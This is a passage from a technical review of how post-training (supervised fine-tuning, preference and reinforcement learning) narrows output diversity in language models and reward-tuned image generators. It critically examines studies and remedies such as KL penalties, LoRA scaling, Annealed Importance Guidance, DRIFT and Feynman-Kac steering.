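The comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of data and method, because Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already been through that stage. The Think model had 38% of the base model's variety, and training it on Instruct's broader data raised this to 62%. The 38-point loss in the table is therefore a loss of 62 points followed by a gain of 24. The broader data may have restored the variety, but the researchers acknowledge that retraining an already narrowed model could also have contributed. The datasets also differ in more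 than their number of sources, since Instruct's includes examples of calling software functions and leaves out the reasoning. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the base model on the same prompts, one with answers from two teachers and the other with answers from ten.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, controlled the data instead. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, whose two answers represented opposite sides of a cultural divide, such as individualism and collectivism. They trained models to favour one side with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. With all three methods, the favoured side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers, including those on topics left out of training. With supervised fine-tuning, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. One-sided training data can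 therefore narrow a model without any preference fine-tuning. But DPO and RLHF were applied to different models, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. Real training data are also rarely so one-sided.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer correct answers?

A model that stops making mistakes will usually produce less varied answers, but this loss of variety matters to few users. To separate it from a loss of variety among correct answers, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares the embedding distance among all 16 answers with the distance among only the correct ones, on six tasks with checkable answers. If the distance drops just as much among correct answers, removing errors cannot explain the drop.

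The table shows the calculation for the finished Instruct model. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and MBPP consists of short programming problems.

| Task | All answers, base to Instruct | Correct answers, base to Instruct | Share of the drop that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
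| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

The researchers report 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. They report only 38% for MBPP, but their scores give 62% for Instruct and 65% for Think. They may have swapped this share with the share for removed errors, which is 38% in Instruct.

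On most of these tasks, more than half of the drop comes from correct answers becoming less varied. These shares are rough because the second comparison includes only problems the model solved at least twice in 16 attempts, so the base model's score covers fewer problems, and probably easier ones. The HumanEval figure is the least reliable, since the researchers report the base model's accuracy on it as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

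On MBPP, the average structural distance between correct solutions fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think. As in the tests by Shypula and colleagues, working programs became more alike even as they became more common.

### Answers without a chain of thought

Reasoning before answering might itself reduce the variety of Think's answers, by leading every attempt to the same conclusion. To test this, the researchers inserted an empty reasoning block after the prompt, so that the same model answered without reasoning first. Its accuracy fell from 93% to 75% on GSM8K and from 88% to 56% on HumanEval.

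On most tasks, variety remained low when Think answered without its reasoning. Excluding the three summarisation tasks, its embedding distance averages 0.118 both with and without reasoning. The researchers conclude that the narrowing lies in the model's weights. In their view, supervised fine-tuning had already made a small range of answers likely for each prompt, so the model gives similar answers whether or not it reasons first. The test measured only final answers, and the reasoning behind them may vary more.

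Summaries were an exception and became more diverse without the reasoning, although the researchers write that removing it recovered diversity in no case. Embedding distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.353, and rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summaries also got much worse. The share that a language model judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 13% for Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% for news. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore come from summaries that are bad in different ways.

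### What preference training does after supervised fine-tuning

Preference training can reduce diversity further after supervised fine-tuning. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) applied supervised fine-tuning to a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, then trained it with reinforcement learning against a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the model's probabilities for the first token of an answer became more concentrated with every pass through the data, and repeated answers to the same prompt became more alike in meaning and style. The comparison starts from the supervised model, so this loss came from the reinforcement-learning stage.

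Tomihari's explanation concerns how training on one answer affects others. A language model turns each context, meaning the prompt and the text so far, into a feature vector $\phi$, and a final layer turns this into a score for every possible next token. Suppose that a sampled answer with reward $r$ contained token $y$ in context $i$. One part of the resulting update changes the token scores in another context by an amount proportional to

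$$r\,\langle \phi,\phi_i\rangle\,(e_y-\pi_i),$$

where $\langle \phi,\phi_i\rangle$ measures how well the two feature vectors align, $e_y$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for all others, and $\pi_i$ holds the model's token probabilities in context $i$. If the vectors align and the reward is positive, the sampled token receives the largest boost in the other context as well, whatever that context is about. The average cosine between feature vectors was 0.61 for Pythia and 0.66 for a Qwen model, so such spillover should be common. The model sampled $y$ from its own distribution, and the update therefore tends to strengthen what it already prefers.

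This argument covers one sampled answer at a time. If every answer earned the same reward, the boosts would cancel on average, because a token gains when the model samples it and loses when the model samples something else. Lasting concentration also requires either rewards that favour already likely tokens or chance differences in which answers the model samples. The experiment shows that concentration occurred, but not how much of it came from the spillover.

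In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) drew on psychology to test whether a language model can stand in for a population of people who think differently. In one test, each of 150 simulated people named a colour for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation", and did so twice. If everyone shares the same associations, two answers from one person differ about as much as answers from two people. Real people's answers varied more between people than within one person, by an average of 15.82 on the researchers' scale. A second test estimated the probability that a group held more than one concept of an animal or a politician. For people, the average was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

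Murthy and colleagues compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, with one model in each pair having gone through preference fine-tuning. No model matched human diversity, and the preference-tuned models generally showed less diversity than their partners. Most of the preference data came from AI judges. Differences in supervised fine-tuning could explain some of the gaps. Tulu-DPO was trained starting from Tulu, but the two Zephyr models share only a base model with their partners, and the Llama pair compares a chat model with its base model.

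### The chat template

Developers usually wrap a user's request in a chat template, a fixed set of markers showing where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The same markers appear throughout instruction tuning. To test whether they reduce variety, Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models nine tasks, once with the full template and once with only the instruction, without changing the models' weights.

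The bare instruction gave more varied outputs than the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it raised embedding distance from 0.33 to 0.42 on one set of story prompts and from 0.19 to 0.38 on another. When the researchers asked a model for 1,024 random news items, the bare instruction produced headlines about sport, health, politics and other subjects, while the template produced almost nothing but science.

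Replacing the template's markers with meaningless ones increased diversity only a little, and even plain labels for the user and the assistant left outputs less varied than the bare instruction did. With the full template, the model's token probabilities were more concentrated early in the answer, where a choice constrains everything that follows. One of the five models, a version of Tulu 3, had supervised fine-tuning but no preference fine-tuning. Removing the template still raised its embedding distance on the first set of story prompts from 0.52 to 0.62, so the effect doesn't depend on preference fine-tuning.

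These scores count all outputs, good or bad. A model that receives a bare instruction may sometimes continue the instruction instead of carrying it out, which would add useless variety. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with several formats and found that using the same format in training and in use matters for GSM8K and IFEval, but little for tests of factual knowledge. Removing the template is therefore more promising for stories than for tasks that need an exact answer.

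### What narrowing costs later selection

Best-of-n depends on differences in score among the candidates. If the scores for one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so halving the standard deviation halves the gain.

Tomihari compared best-of-$n$ selection on the Pythia model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model's lead in reward shrank as $n$ grew. Training therefore worked partly by making good answers more likely on the first draw, and selection could already find many of those answers among the supervised model's samples.

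*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports a similar pattern for majority voting, which returns the most common of 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80% but added only 0.4 points to Think's 93%. For every version, including the base model, at least one of the 16 answers was correct on 94% to 97% of the problems. Think therefore had little room to improve, and a perfect selector would have done about as well with the base model's samples as with Think's.

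A fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. On algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both answered about 49% correctly with a single attempt. Voting added 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as varied. The researchers attribute the larger gain to this variety, but voting counts only final results, so different routes to the same result cannot help directly. RL-Zero's mistakes were probably also more scattered, so they outvoted the correct answer less often. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where a model's most common answer is wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Think scored 8.6% with one answer and 6.9% with voting.

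Another kind of loss appears when a model gets many tries at a problem. If it solves the problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries, known as pass@k, is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 256 tries, this chance is 92% for $p = 0.01$ but only 23% for $p = 0.001$. A model can therefore become much less likely to solve hard problems in many tries even if its single-try accuracy barely changes.

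Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, observed this in a Qwen mathematics model trained with automatically checked rewards. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, its accuracy on two difficult test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the training was on problems the model could already solve, which concentrated its probability on fewer solutions without helping it solve new problems. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight training attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's level on difficult tests. Even the narrowed model solved far more problems with 256 attempts than with one, so selection could still improve its results substantially,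 given a way to recognise correct answers.

### Can sampling repair the loss?

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* concludes that the loss "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how a trained model is used. The paper tests too few such changes to support this claim in general. The only remedy the researchers tried on the trained models was removing the chain of thought, which increased variety in summaries but greatly reduced their quality. They varied the temperature only for the base model, whose embedding distance was 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended setting of 1. That rules out temperature as the explanation for a 62% loss, but it does not show what a higher temperature would do for Think or Instruct. They also did not test removing the chat template, which Yun and colleagues found to increase variety with the weights unchanged.

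Murthy and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 2 and gave each simulated person a race, gender, home town, age and job, but no model matched human diversity. A higher temperature makes each simulated person less consistent, so it can add noise without making the simulated people differ from one another.

Training can also make prompting less effective. As Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a value divide, explicit instructions to answer from the other side increasingly failed, mostly because the models could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of this ability and largely preserved the models' ordinary answers, but this changed the models' weights, not just their prompts.

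## Experiments on reward-tuned image generators

Unlike most language models, image generators often go straight from pretraining to reward fine-tuning, so comparing a tuned generator with its pretrained version shows the whole loss of diversity. In such comparisons, reinforcement learning has roughly halved some measures of per-prompt diversity. The size of the loss depends on the reward, the training algorithm and which denoising steps the tuned model controls.

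### DRaFT with two reward models

In 2024, Jena and colleagues compared several ways of limiting diversity loss. They used DRaFT to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 (SD1.4) and the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with two reward models, PickScore and HPSv2. PickScore was trained on the choices of web app users, who typed prompts and chose between two images for each. HPSv2 was trained on 798,000 choices between pairs of images, each made by a single annotator.

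The gradient passed through only the last of 25 sampling steps, and training changed only a small set of added weights, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Even so, DRaFT without a penalty lost much of the base model's variation in pose and background. To compare remedies, the team generated 50 images for each of 40 complex prompts and measured how well they covered the base model's images. They plotted the results without exact values, so readers can rank the methods but can't get percentages.

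One remedy was a KL penalty, calculated from the squared difference between the tuned and original models' noise predictions. The experiments covered eight strengths from 0.1 to 50. SDXL gave its best images at 10, but SD1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1, so a developer can't carry a setting over from one model to another. Each strength needed its own training run of 32 GPU-hours, so testing all eight took 256 GPU-hours for one model and one reward.

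LoRA scaling needs only one run. After training, one multiplies the added weights by a number $\alpha'$ between 0 and 1:

$$\theta = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + \alpha'\,\theta_{\mathrm{LoRA}}.$$

Jena and colleagues show that, if the training loss is locally convex, scaling the LoRA update by $\alpha' = 1/(1+\alpha)$ gives the same weights as training with a penalty of strength $\alpha$ on the distance from the original weights. A penalty of strength 1, for instance, halves the change in the weights. LoRA scaling tended to give a better trade-off between reward and diversity with PickScore, while the KL penalty tended to do better with HPSv2.

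The DRaFT researchers had earlier tried to prevent collapse by randomly disabling over 95% of the reward model during training, but the outputs still collapsed. Jena and colleagues explain that averaging over the random choices defines a new reward, which has its own best image.

### Annealed Importance Guidance

A KL penalty and LoRA scaling both apply at every denoising step. Jena and colleagues argue that this is wasteful because early and late steps do different jobs. A noisy image at step $t$ has the form

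$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise increases. Suppose that only two images exist, represented by the numbers −1 and 1, and that they are equally likely. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, the noisy versions centre on −0.95 and 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a sample at 0.95 almost certainly came from the image at 1. When $\bar\alpha_t = 0.01$, the centres are −0.1 and 0.1 and the standard deviation is nearly 1. A sample at 0.1 then came from the image at 1 with a probability of only 50.5%.

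Sampling starts from noise and ends with an image. The early steps largely settle composition and pose, and the late steps refine the image by adding detail. A tuned model that controls the early steps can therefore steer every seed towards the same composition.

Annealed Importance Guidance (AIG) gives the early steps to the base model. At each step, the sampler runs both models on the current noisy image and averages their predictions:

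$$\gamma(t)\,f_{\mathrm{base}}(x_t,t) + \bigl(1-\gamma(t)\bigr)\,f_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x_t,t).$$

It uses this average to remove some noise, then repeats the process with a smaller weight on the base model. The weight starts at 1 and ends at 0, following

$$\gamma(t) = 1 - \left(\frac{T-t}{T}\right)^p,$$

where $T$ is the starting time and $p$ sets how long the base model stays in control.

| Share of sampling completed | Base weight, $p=1$ | Base weight, $p=2$ | Base weight, $p=5$ |
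|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A user can change $p$ without retraining, but running two models at each step roughly doubles the network computation. With PickScore, AIG gave a better trade-off between reward and diversity than either the KL penalty or LoRA scaling, though LoRA scaling came close when FID was the measure of diversity. AIG's advantage was smaller with HPSv2.

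The comparison may be unfair to the KL penalty. Jena and colleagues calculated its gradient only through the last few sampling steps, and their training used just the last one. The penalty therefore probably could not directly correct the early steps, which they say matter most for variety.

In the user study, participants saw nine images from AIG beside nine from unpenalised DRaFT. They judged the AIG images better and more varied for both models and both rewards. Giving each participant equal weight made little difference. But the participants didn't compare AIG with the other remedies, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer it to a well-chosen KL penalty.

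AIG also assumes that a high-reward image lies close to what the base model has begun to draw. This is reasonable when the reward mostly changes style. But if the prompt asks for four cats and the early steps have laid out three, the tuned model may have no easy way to add another. Consistent with this, Jena and colleagues found little improvement in how well images matched their prompts.

### Using or training only some of the steps

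Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2025), in *ImageReFL*, tried a simpler schedule, in which the base model runs the first steps and the tuned model runs the rest. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) and SDXL with ReFL, then generated five images for each of 400 prompts. They measured per-prompt diversity as the average cosine distance between embeddings from DINO, an image-recognition network. One of their quality scores came from MPS, a model of human preferences that they didn't use for training.

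In the table, each cell gives diversity first and the MPS quality score second.

| Model and training reward | ReFL alone | ReFL with AIG | ReFL with a switch | ImageReFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, HPSv2.1 | 0.172 / 15.50 | 0.231 / 14.94 | 0.220 / 15.45 | 0.220 / 15.55 |
| SD1.5, PickScore | 0.179 / 12.66 | 0.229 / 11.80 | 0.219 / 12.76 | 0.217 / 13.19 |
| SDXL, HPSv2.1 | 0.153 / 16.36 | 0.233 / 15.71 | 0.232 / 16.32 | 0.212 / 16.32 |
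| SDXL, PickScore | 0.122 / 15.11 | 0.206 / 14.34 | 0.217 / 15.41 | 0.209 / 15.53 |

Switching models raised diversity by 22% to 77% over ReFL alone, with almost no loss of quality by this measure. AIG reached similar diversity but lowered the quality score in every case. Sorokin and colleagues tested AIG at only one setting, which they chose to roughly match their own method's diversity. This result doesn't contradict the earlier ranking, because Jena and colleagues hadn't compared AIG with an abrupt switch.

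The table has no figures for the base models, so it cannot show how much variety ReFL removed or how much the switch restored. The switch also changed the guidance as well as the weights. Sorokin and colleagues used classifier-free guidance with the base model but not with the tuned one, because each gave better images that way.

An experiment in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning* (Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar, 2024) supports the idea that early sampling steps matter most. They fine-tuned a celebrity-face generator with DDPO, then started sampling with the tuned model and switched to the base model at different points. Even when they switched halfway through, the result stayed close to the tuned model's image. They used only 15 samples for each of three rewards.

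They then developed Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF), which applies DDPO to only part of the sampling process. HRF adds noise to a clean image up to a chosen step, denoises it several times with different random noise, and rewards the best results. The starting image fixes much of the composition, so training mostly affects finer features. HRF uses fixed ranges of starting steps, while a second version, HRF-D, chooses a starting step that gives a large gain in reward without changing the images too much.

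The table gives results for a reward based on the LAION aesthetic score, which is trained on human ratings. The Vendi scores use CLIP embeddings of 2,142 images. This generator takes no text prompt, so the scores measure the diversity of its output as a whole.

| | Base model | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean aesthetic score | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Vendi score | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |

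DDPO reduced the effective number of distinct images by 56%. HRF reduced it by only 4%, but achieved just 16% of DDPO's gain in aesthetic score, so Barceló and colleagues overstate HRF's result when they call the rewards similar. HRF-D is the more interesting result because it achieved 68% of DDPO's gain with a 7% loss of diversity. Part of its advantage could come from stopping at a lower reward. A fairer test would also measure DDPO's diversity when its own score passed 5.41 during training.

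DRaFT and ReFL already send their gradients through only one or a few late steps, yet they still affect composition. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that this happens because the tuned model carries out every step when generating training images. The same weights serve all the steps, so a change learned at the end also alters the beginning. By the last steps, the image may already have the features that the reward favours, so training may do little to teach the model how to improve an image that lacks them at that stage.

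This would explain why their switch worked well only when the ReFL model handled at least half of the sampling. In the table, it handled 30 of 40 steps for SD1.5 and 20 for SDXL. Their second method, ImageReFL, trains on real photographs with added noise, so the tuned model has to improve the photograph's composition instead of generating its own. An ordinary denoising loss helps preserve its ability to make realistic images, and every fourth update is a normal ReFL update.

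ImageReFL then needs the tuned model for only 10 steps with SD1.5 and 5 with SDXL. Its diversity was lower than that of the simple switch in three of the four comparisons and no higher in the fourth. The extra training therefore mainly improved quality. In a user study with 20 participants and 4,800 votes, ImageReFL won 69% to 77% of comparisons with ordinary ReFL on diversity. It won about 69% to 73% on attractiveness, except with SD1.5 trained on HPSv2.1, where it won 46%.

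### How much variety GRPO removes

The 2026 study of DRIFT, a method for preserving diversity during reinforcement learning, gives exact figures for the base models. Liu and colleagues trained SD1.5 on prompts for 45 common animals, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a newer flow-matching model, on more complex scenes. Their main baseline was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind Flow-GRPO. They generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts, using the same seeds for every model.

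The table shows the results with PickScore as the reward. Recall uses the base model's images as its reference set.

| Model and metric | Base model | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD1.5, DreamSim distance | 0.748 | 0.380 | 0.415 | 0.570 |
| SD1.5, CLIP distance | 0.268 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.143 |
| SD1.5, recall | 1.000 | 0.199 | 0.295 | 0.297 |
| SD3.5-M, DreamSim distance | 0.647 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.469 |
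| SD3.5-M, CLIP distance | 0.213 | 0.097 | 0.109 | 0.124 |
| SD3.5-M, recall | 1.000 | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.172 |

GRPO lowered DreamSim distance by 49% in SD1.5 and 42% in SD3.5-M. With HPSv2 as the reward, the drops were 43% and 40%. The diversity metrics average squared distances, so they show larger percentage drops than ordinary distances would. A 49% drop in squared distance corresponds to about a 29% drop in the typical distance between two images. Plots of the image embeddings show their spread shrinking steadily during training.

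The KL penalty helped only a little, but its coefficient was just 0.001. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much variety a stronger penalty would preserve, or how much it would reduce the reward.

Liu and colleagues also report that the Vendi score of SD1.5 fell from 79 to 37. A set of 40 images cannot have a Vendi score above 40, so they must have pooled images from several prompts. The drop therefore reflects diversity lost both within and across prompts, while the drops in DreamSim and CLIP distance reflect only losses within single prompts.

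### The three parts of DRIFT

DRIFT changes the prompts, the reward and the choice of images used for training. For SD1.5, it generates 16 images per prompt but trains on only the eight that are closest to one another by DreamSim distance. Liu and colleagues call this reward-concentrated sampling. It selects images by similarity rather than directly by reward, but the images in these groups tend to have similar rewards.

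The proposed explanation for why training on similar images preserves variety is that an image with an unusually high reward pulls the model too strongly towards itself. GRPO standardises the rewards within each group. If seven of eight images have equal rewards and one scores higher, that image receives a training signal of 2.65 and the others −0.38, however small the original gap. If the eight rewards are evenly spaced, the best image receives 1.53.

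Another reason may be that when all eight images have a similar composition, differences in reward come mostly from details, so the update is less likely to favour one composition over another. Training on later denoising steps may preserve variety for the same reason. Liu and colleagues don't test the two explanations separately.

The second change adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training. The noise is strongest at the start of sampling and fades to zero 60% of the way through, so it varies the overall scene more than the details. Training with noise increased diversity even when the finished model received prompts without it. Adding noise only after training gave no noticeable gain, so the benefit must come from what the model learned.

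The third change gives each image a bonus for its average distance from the others in its group. A cap on the bonus prevents strange or broken images from scoring highly. DRIFT also standardises the main reward and the bonus separately before adding them, because their scales differ and shift during training.

Liu and colleagues' bonus changes what the model is trained to do, although they cite a standard reinforcement learning theorem to argue that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The theorem applies only if the bonus terms cancel by the end of each attempt, but here they add up to the diversity of the finished image. Suppose one image has a reward of 1.0 and a distance of 0.2, and another has a reward of 0.9 and a distance of 0.6. With a weight of 0.5 on distance, the totals are 1.1 and 1.2, so the second image becomes the better one. This change in the training objective is probably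 why the bonus helps.

In separate tests on SD1.5 with PickScore, each of the three changes improved both reward and diversity, and combining all three worked best. Generating and comparing the extra images made each round of training 28% slower.

### What the gains mean

Liu and colleagues report that DRIFT achieved 3.88% to 81.42% more diversity than other fine-tuning methods at a similar reward. Each figure is an average over five or six baselines for one combination of metric, model and reward. The gains are relative to other fine-tuned models, not the pretrained generator.

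The 81.42% figure concerns recall in SD3.5-M, where the baselines had fallen to between 0.07 and 0.14. DRIFT raised recall to 0.17, so most of the base model's range was still missing. Measured by DreamSim distance, DRIFT recovered 52% of the diversity that GRPO had removed from SD1.5 and 34% of what it had removed from SD3.5-M. Its images were still 24% and 27% less varied, respectively, than the base models' images. Liu and colleagues claim only to have mitigated diversity collapse.

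At the other extreme, the 3.88% gain is in the Vendi score for SD1.5 with HPSv2. A rival method, DiverseGRPO, scored 48.7 on that measure, better than DRIFT's 45.9.

On SD1.5 with PickScore, DRIFT also had a reward of 0.919 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.593 for GRPO. Liu and colleagues compared diversity at checkpoints with similar rewards, and rewards at checkpoints with similar diversity. DRIFT's reward here and its diversity in the table therefore probably come from different stages of training, and one model may not have had both. On larger sets of 100 and 200 prompts, DRIFT improved on the baselines by an average of 35% in diversity and 21% in reward.

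### The algorithm and the reward also matter

Changes to the training algorithm can affect both reward and diversity. Liu and colleagues, for example, generated 16 images per prompt in two runs, training on all 16 in the first and on only the eight most alike in the second. The second run ended with higher diversity (0.582 versus 0.468 by DreamSim distance) and higher reward (0.730 versus 0.536).

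Selecting the images differently therefore improved both reward and diversity with the same reward model. The result comes from one generator and one reward, so it shows that the two can improve together, but not how often they do. Choosing between two ordinary algorithms, DDPO and GRPO, made much less difference. With PickScore on SD1.5, DDPO had a reward of 0.585 and a DreamSim distance of 0.397, compared with 0.593 and 0.380 for GRPO.

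The reward can determine whether variety rises or falls. When Barceló and colleagues rewarded their face generator for small compressed files, DDPO raised its Vendi score from 10.34 to 13.04. When they rewarded large files, the score fell to 8.63. An image can be easy to compress because it is dark or blurred or has a plain background, whereas the aesthetic reward drew the faces towards one attractive type. But the added variety may have little value. Barceló and colleagues warn that a score above the base model's can reflect images unlike any the base model would produce.

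The diversity losses under DDPO, DRaFT, ReFL and GRPO also don't establish what happens under Diffusion-DPO, which uses no reward model. None of these four studies measured its effect on diversity. Jena and colleagues say their proof of collapse to a single image applies whatever the training algorithm, and they give DPO as an example. But the proof covers objectives that contain only expected reward, and Diffusion-DPO's objective also limits departures from a reference model. Sorokin and colleagues note that training directly on preference data has brought only modest gains on the usual preference scores. A method that changes the generator less may also remove less variety, but that needs testing.

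### Narrowing, over-optimisation and style

A generator can exploit errors in a reward model and still make varied images, although researchers often call any loss of variety "reward hacking". Detecting over-optimisation requires a measure of quality that wasn't used in training.

Sorokin and colleagues compared four methods using SDXL trained on PickScore. ReFL alone had the highest PickScore, at 24.71. The simple switch scored 24.45 but did better on MPS and matched prompts more closely, so ReFL's extra PickScore probably came partly from features that didn't improve the images. In SD1.5, ReFL added patches of light to backgrounds and drew similar faces for different prompts, which suggests both over-optimisation and a loss of across-prompt diversity. Jena and colleagues likewise found that images from unpenalised DRaFT always matched prompts less well than the base model's, as measured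 by CLIP.

A developer may, however, want a change of style. DRaFT made images more cartoon-like with both rewards. That could be welcome for illustrations, but images also looked this way when the prompt asked for a photograph. Spectral Distance can be insensitive to such a shift, but it does not measure whether the new style suits the prompt.

Recall against the base model falls when the style of the images changes. Liu and colleagues also tested a sampling method that leaves the weights unchanged. It produced more varied images than base SD1.5 on the other three diversity metrics, but its recall was only 0.66. The fall in recall to 0.20 under GRPO therefore probably overstates the loss of variety.

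DreamSim and CLIP distances avoid this problem because they compare the tuned model's images with one another. Across the two models and two rewards, GRPO lowered DreamSim distance by 40% to 49% and CLIP distance by 33% to 59%, so the images became more alike rather than only shifting away from the base model's. Some of this loss of variety could be stylistic. If a base model mixes photographs and drawings for a prompt that specifies neither, and the tuned model always returns drawings, these distances will fall even if the subjects and layouts vary as much as before. The sample images suggest that content narrowed too, since the baseline methods repeated the same dog breeds, poses and backgrounds.

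The base model's variety may also include failures, such as malformed animals or images that ignore part of the prompt. These studies report quality and diversity separately, and none measures variety only among images that people would accept. In Shypula and colleagues' tests on code, counting only working programs reversed the apparent loss of variety. Something similar could happen with image generators on prompts that the base model usually gets wrong, such as those that specify exact counts or positions. It is less likely on simple prompts, such as a single common animal, because most of the base model's images are probably usable.

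## Selection among samples in image generators

Fine-tuning with DDPO, DRaFT and GRPO reduced image diversity in each case, but part of that loss may come from the reward, since fewer kinds of image score highly. Selecting high-scoring samples can raise the same reward without any training. If selection keeps more diversity at the same reward, the extra loss under fine-tuning probably comes from the training.

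### Choosing among finished images

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, tested best-of-4 on several Stable Diffusion models. For each prompt, they kept the image with the highest score from ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences. They then evaluated these images on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether an image contains the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. With SD1.5, best-of-4 raised the GenEval score from 0.448 to 0.524, while a Diffusion-DPO version of the model scored 0.467 with one image per prompt. With SDXL, best-of-4 scored 0.635 and the Diffusion-DPO version scored 0.581.

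Selection therefore did better on accuracy but required four times as much denoising per image. The comparison includes GenEval and two preference scores but no measure of diversity. A diversity score would have been hard to interpret because the methods reached very different rewards. On SD1.5, ImageReward was 0.737 for best-of-4 and 0.343 for Diffusion-DPO, which was trained without that reward model.

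### Selecting part-way through

Best-of-4 finishes three images only to discard them. Particle methods drop weak candidates earlier. Singhal and colleagues call their version Feynman-Kac (FK) steering.

Suppose FK steering runs four particles for the prompt about an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn. Each particle starts from its own noise, and the base model denoises all four for 20 of 100 steps. At this checkpoint, the sampler estimates each finished image from the network's prediction, and the reward model scores the estimates. Say the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each particle gets a weight of $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of selection. At $\lambda = 10$, the setting Singhal and colleagues used for images, the particles' shares of the total weight are 3%, 9%, 24% and 64%.

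The sampler then draws four particles with these probabilities, putting each one back before the next draw. A particle drawn twice continues as two copies, and one that is never drawn is discarded. On average, 2.1 of the original four survive, and in 17% of runs all four draws pick the best one. Denoising resumes with fresh noise for each copy until the next checkpoint, where the procedure repeats. The sampler then scores the finished images and usually returns the best.

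FK steering and penalised training both target the tilted distribution. FK steering uses $\lambda$ in place of $1/\beta$, so $\lambda = 10$ is equivalent to $\beta = 0.1$. FK steering converges to this distribution as the number of particles grows, but the runs described here often use only four.

The weights at the checkpoints, which Singhal and colleagues call potentials, must multiply to the reward factor in the tilted distribution:

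$$\prod_t G_t = e^{\lambda r(x_0)}.$$

Many potentials satisfy this. The "difference" potential depends on how much the estimated reward has risen since the last checkpoint. If the four scores stay the same, every particle has an equal chance at the second checkpoint. The "max" potential depends on the highest estimate so far, so the same scores produce the 3%, 9%, 24% and 64% split again. The final weight divides out this repeated favouring, but it can't restore particles the sampler has already dropped. Singhal and colleagues found that the max potential gave better GenEval scores and could leave the particles less varied.

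They describe SVDD, an earlier method, as a more extreme case. At every step, SVDD keeps only the particle with the highest estimated reward and replaces the others with copies of it.

### Copies of one ancestor

Resampling can make a batch of images alike even when it has no effect on any single image. Suppose that all four particles get the same score at every checkpoint. Each draw then picks a particle purely by chance, so any one returned image, taken alone, follows the base model's distribution exactly. But two survivors come from the same particle with probability 1/4 after one round. With $k$ particles and $m$ rounds, the probability that two survivors share an ancestor is

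$$1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^m.$$

If all scores are equal and particles are resampled independently, the chance that two particles share an ancestor after five rounds is 76% with four particles and 8% with 64. Unequal scores make shared ancestry more likely. Some samplers reduce the problem by resampling only when the weights become uneven.

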